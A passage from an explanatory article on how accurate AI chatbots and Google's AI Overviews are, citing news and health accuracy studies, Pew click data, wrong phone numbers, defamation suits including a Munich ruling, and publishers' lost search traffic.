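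A year later chatbots were much better at news, at least when the questions were clear. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, mostly within a day of publication. Two versions of Gemini 3 scored 96% and 94%. The best systems lost 11 to 13 points when they had to answer in their own words. When the questions contained a subtle false detail, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. People who half-remember a story ask questions like these, which resemble Fowler's search for a restaurant that did not exist.

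The same kind of product can look excellent or poor depending on how errors are counted. In May 2026, a few months after the BBC test, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. A multiple-choice test such as the BBC's counts only whether the model picked the right option, so a long answer with one wrong date could pass it but fail Forum AI's.

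Agnoli and colleagues found the same thing when they graded AI Overviews on health against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Their AI grader agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another. On a general check for factual errors, 93% of the overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. One such claim was that blood tests every two weeks were enough for a drug that could become toxic within days.

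Omissions were the larger problem. The overviews earned only 22% of the points for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a patient needs. The criteria were designed for somewhat longer answers than Google gives, so brevity explains part of the low score. Google did much better on emergencies, where its overviews conveyed the right level of urgency for 95% of 413 questions, or all but about 21.

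## Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

A wrong AI answer usually harms someone other than Google, such as a reader who acts on it or a business it falsely describes as fraudulent. In May 2026 a German court held Google directly responsible for the content of its AI Overviews. Google said it would appeal. The main American cases are still at an early stage. Many of the websites that supply the information are losing visitors, and in September 2026 a federal judge dismissed two companies' antitrust claims over the lost traffic.

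### The argument that users carry the risk

Google benefits from answering quickly. It credits its AI features with rapid growth in searches, and it sells advertising alongside them. It warns users that the answers may contain mistakes, which leaves them to do the checking. If they don't check and the answer is wrong, they suffer the consequences.

Fowler has made parts of this argument, but the full version is a reconstruction. In his Substack essay, he describes finding design decisions that "work against us", though he does not apply the idea to AI answers. In 2024 he complained that Google had placed a poor answer above better ones. That comes close to accusing Google of putting its own interests first, but the independent accounts of the column don't quote him saying so or objecting to disclaimers. The 2025 librarian test reportedly ended with advice to users to verify sources and dates.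 The advice is sensible, but it makes checking the user's job, which is what the argument criticizes.

Google's disclaimers are easy to miss. Its help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes, according to Search Engine Journal, but few people read help pages before searching. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes a small notice that appeared at the bottom of some AI answers only after users clicked "Show more". The notice called generative AI experimental and recommended consulting a professional for legal advice.

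Google has nevertheless relied on its disclaimers in court. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that an AI Overview could not have defamed a man because the disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe it conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report. Google also says in public that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. Both claims can be true, but people looking for facts would have little use for an answer that nobody takes as fact.

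### Do people check the answers?

One reasonable reply to the argument is that ordinary search also left users to judge what they read, and AI Overviews provide links for anyone who wants to check. Another is that the overviews save time, which is valuable even if an occasional answer is wrong.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without.

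In Pew's data, at most about 9% of visits to pages with a summary led straight to a listed page where the user could have checked the answer. The rate of checking was probably lower, since people also click to read more or buy something. But Pew recorded only the next page each person opened, so it would have missed anyone who checked by running a second search and then opening a result.

The figures also partly support the first reply. Even without an AI summary, most searches did not lead to a click on a result, which suggests that people were not carefully comparing sources before AI Overviews arrived. But ordinary results show separate sites, so readers may see that they disagree. An overview combines them into one answer, which can hide the disagreement.

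The figures also don't prove that summaries caused people to click less. Summaries appeared on 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, so the searches with summaries were quite different from those without. Someone typing the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone asking how tall a building is may need only the number. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, and some results may have changed since the original search.

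A user who opens a link may still miss an error. The studies of citations found that the linked pages often don't support everything in an overview. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, told AARP, an American organization for older people, that links can make matters worse by creating "a false sense of validity".

The strongest reply is that overviews save time. If an overview saves a minute and checking it takes two, checking every answer takes longer than ignoring the overview and reading the links. It makes more sense to check only when a mistake would have serious consequences. This works fairly well for a question about a drug dose, where the danger is obvious, but badly for a question that seems trivial, because the user has no particular reason to be careful.

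Users can also avoid the overviews by choosing "More" and then "Web", which brings up a page with only links, according to AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*. But they have to know about the option and select it after searching.

### The wrong police number in Salem

In June 2025, people who searched Google for the police non-emergency line in Salem, Oregon, found a private number at the top of the results. It belonged to the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. Callers left him voicemails meant for the police, including reports of someone driving erratically on the highway.

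Mitchell told AARP that her husband's number appeared nowhere else on the internet and concluded that Google's AI had made it up. Her explanation is plausible, since an invented number can happen to belong to a real person, but it is unconfirmed.

The callers lost time, and the police may not have heard about a dangerous driver. Mitchell's husband also bore the consequences of the mistake, although he had not searched for anything. He had no disclaimer to read or link to check, and the overview had not saved him any time. The usual replies to the risk-shifting argument assume that the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit, which was not true for him.

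Google told AARP, as it usually does, that errors are rare. It said that with billions of queries a day there were "bound to be some oddities" and that it used such examples to improve its systems. A low error rate is little comfort in a case like this, because many people in one city may look up the same number, and one wrong answer can send all of them to the same stranger.

Other places had the same problem as Salem, and their public agencies had to spend time correcting information they had not published. In October 2025, Deschutes County 9-1-1, also in Oregon, warned that online searches, including AI tools, were giving out the wrong non-emergency number. Its notice, *Need help, but it's not an emergency?* (2025), said more calls were going to office lines that nobody monitored after business hours, which could delay a response. Police in Billings, Montana, issued a similar warning about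 AI Overviews. When a local reporter searched for the number, the overview listed several, all wrong, according to KTVQ's *Billings police*.

### Defamation suits

The best-documented American claim over an AI Overview comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. Google's AI answers had wrongly said that the state attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the company's complaint, Google cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. One was an announcement of the attorney general's case against other solar companies.

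Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025. It listed $388,000 in terminated contracts, with letters from customers showing why they had left, and estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. Google said that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. But PPC Land reported that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit.

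Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed Wolf River. Wolf River has a stronger case than many other plaintiffs because it can point to specific lost sales and does not appear to be a public figure. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private plaintiff generally needs to prove only negligence.

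Other claims are unresolved. The musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing over an AI Overview that linked him to criminal offenses and, according to his lawsuit, led to a canceled concert. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 false statements that he attributes to Google's AI tools, including invented criminal convictions. His suit mainly concerns chatbots, but it raises the same question about disclaimers. The judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) refused to dismiss the case in July, writing that the court could not yet tell what warnings users had seen and leaving the effect of those warnings to be argued later.

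Disclaimers can help a company defend against a defamation claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters' claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings and partly because the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it. Wolf River's customers, by contrast, apparently believed what they read. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, expects AI companies to settle cases they might lose, which would leave few verdicts to guide later cases.

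In January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered complaints and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

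The publisher harmed by the error had to seek a correction itself. Its lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court found that an overview is Google's own statement, because it rewords information and can contain claims that appear on none of the linked pages. It also reasoned that people need search engines, but not AI Overviews,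 to use the internet.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher is still responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense on its own, since many people read no further. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court's reasoning is close to the risk-shifting argument. After losing, Google again said that people could "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

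The ruling has limits. It is a preliminary injunction that orders Google to stop, not an award of damages, and it was not yet final when Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported Google's plan to appeal. The court also did not settle whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained. Other German courts have accepted similar forms of liability, and one of those cases may go to the Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

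All of these lawsuits come from people or companies that the AI made false claims about, not from users who relied on a wrong answer about, say, a ferry timetable or a medicine. Even if every plaintiff won, those users would not automatically have a right to compensation. They might still benefit indirectly, because the threat of damages would give Google a financial reason to prevent more errors.

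### Publishers and lost traffic

When people don't open the links, the websites behind the answers lose visitors and advertising revenue. Google Search traffic to publishers fell 34% in a year, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, reported by Axios and quoted in Slashdot's *Publishers Are Losing Google Traffic As AI Answers Replace Links* (July 2026). Over two years, small publishers lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones did.

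Google's answer is that the remaining visits are worth more, because people who click a link in an AI Overview are more likely to stay on the page. That may be true, but the visits would have to be worth a great deal more to make up for the losses:

| Size of publisher | Search referrals lost over two years | Value each remaining visit would need, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 2.5 times |
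| Medium | 47% | 1.9 times |
| Large | 22% | 1.3 times |

The Chartbeat figures cover all visits from search, so they do not show how much of the decline AI answers caused. The Pew study suggests that AI Overviews alone had a fairly small effect in early 2025. Pages with a summary had about 40% fewer clicks to listed websites, but only 18% of searches produced one. Even if the summaries caused the entire difference, they would have reduced total clicks by about 7%. The effect may have grown since, because AI Mode was not yet widely available then. Changes in Google's rankings and people's use of other chatbots could also have contributed to the decline.

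Falling traffic could eventually make AI answers worse, because a small site may have the only reliable page about a local business or an unusual hobby. If such sites close or stop updating their pages, the software will have less to draw on and users will have fewer places to check its answers. The traffic figures do not show whether this has begun.

Publishers have had little success in American courts. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that it forced publishers to supply material for AI while sending them fewer readers. Chegg, an education technology company, had already filed its own antitrust suit. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in both cases on 30 September 2026, noting that the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. The ruling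 was the publishers' second major setback of the year, after another federal court dismissed a similar suit.

Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, reported that the judge dismissed the claims against Google but acknowledged that publishers had suffered harm. The dismissal therefore does not show that Google's AI answers are harmless to the sites they use. A company can lose business because of a more powerful one without having a valid antitrust claim.

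Fowler's employer, The Washington Post, gets readers through search, so it stood to gain if people distrusted Google's AI answers and clicked on links. For eight years his columns carried a disclosure that Amazon's founder owned the newspaper, but the Post's interest in search traffic was a separate potential conflict. There is little sign that this interest determined his verdicts, since his 2025 test ranked AI Mode first even though it gives people less reason to visit a newspaper's website.
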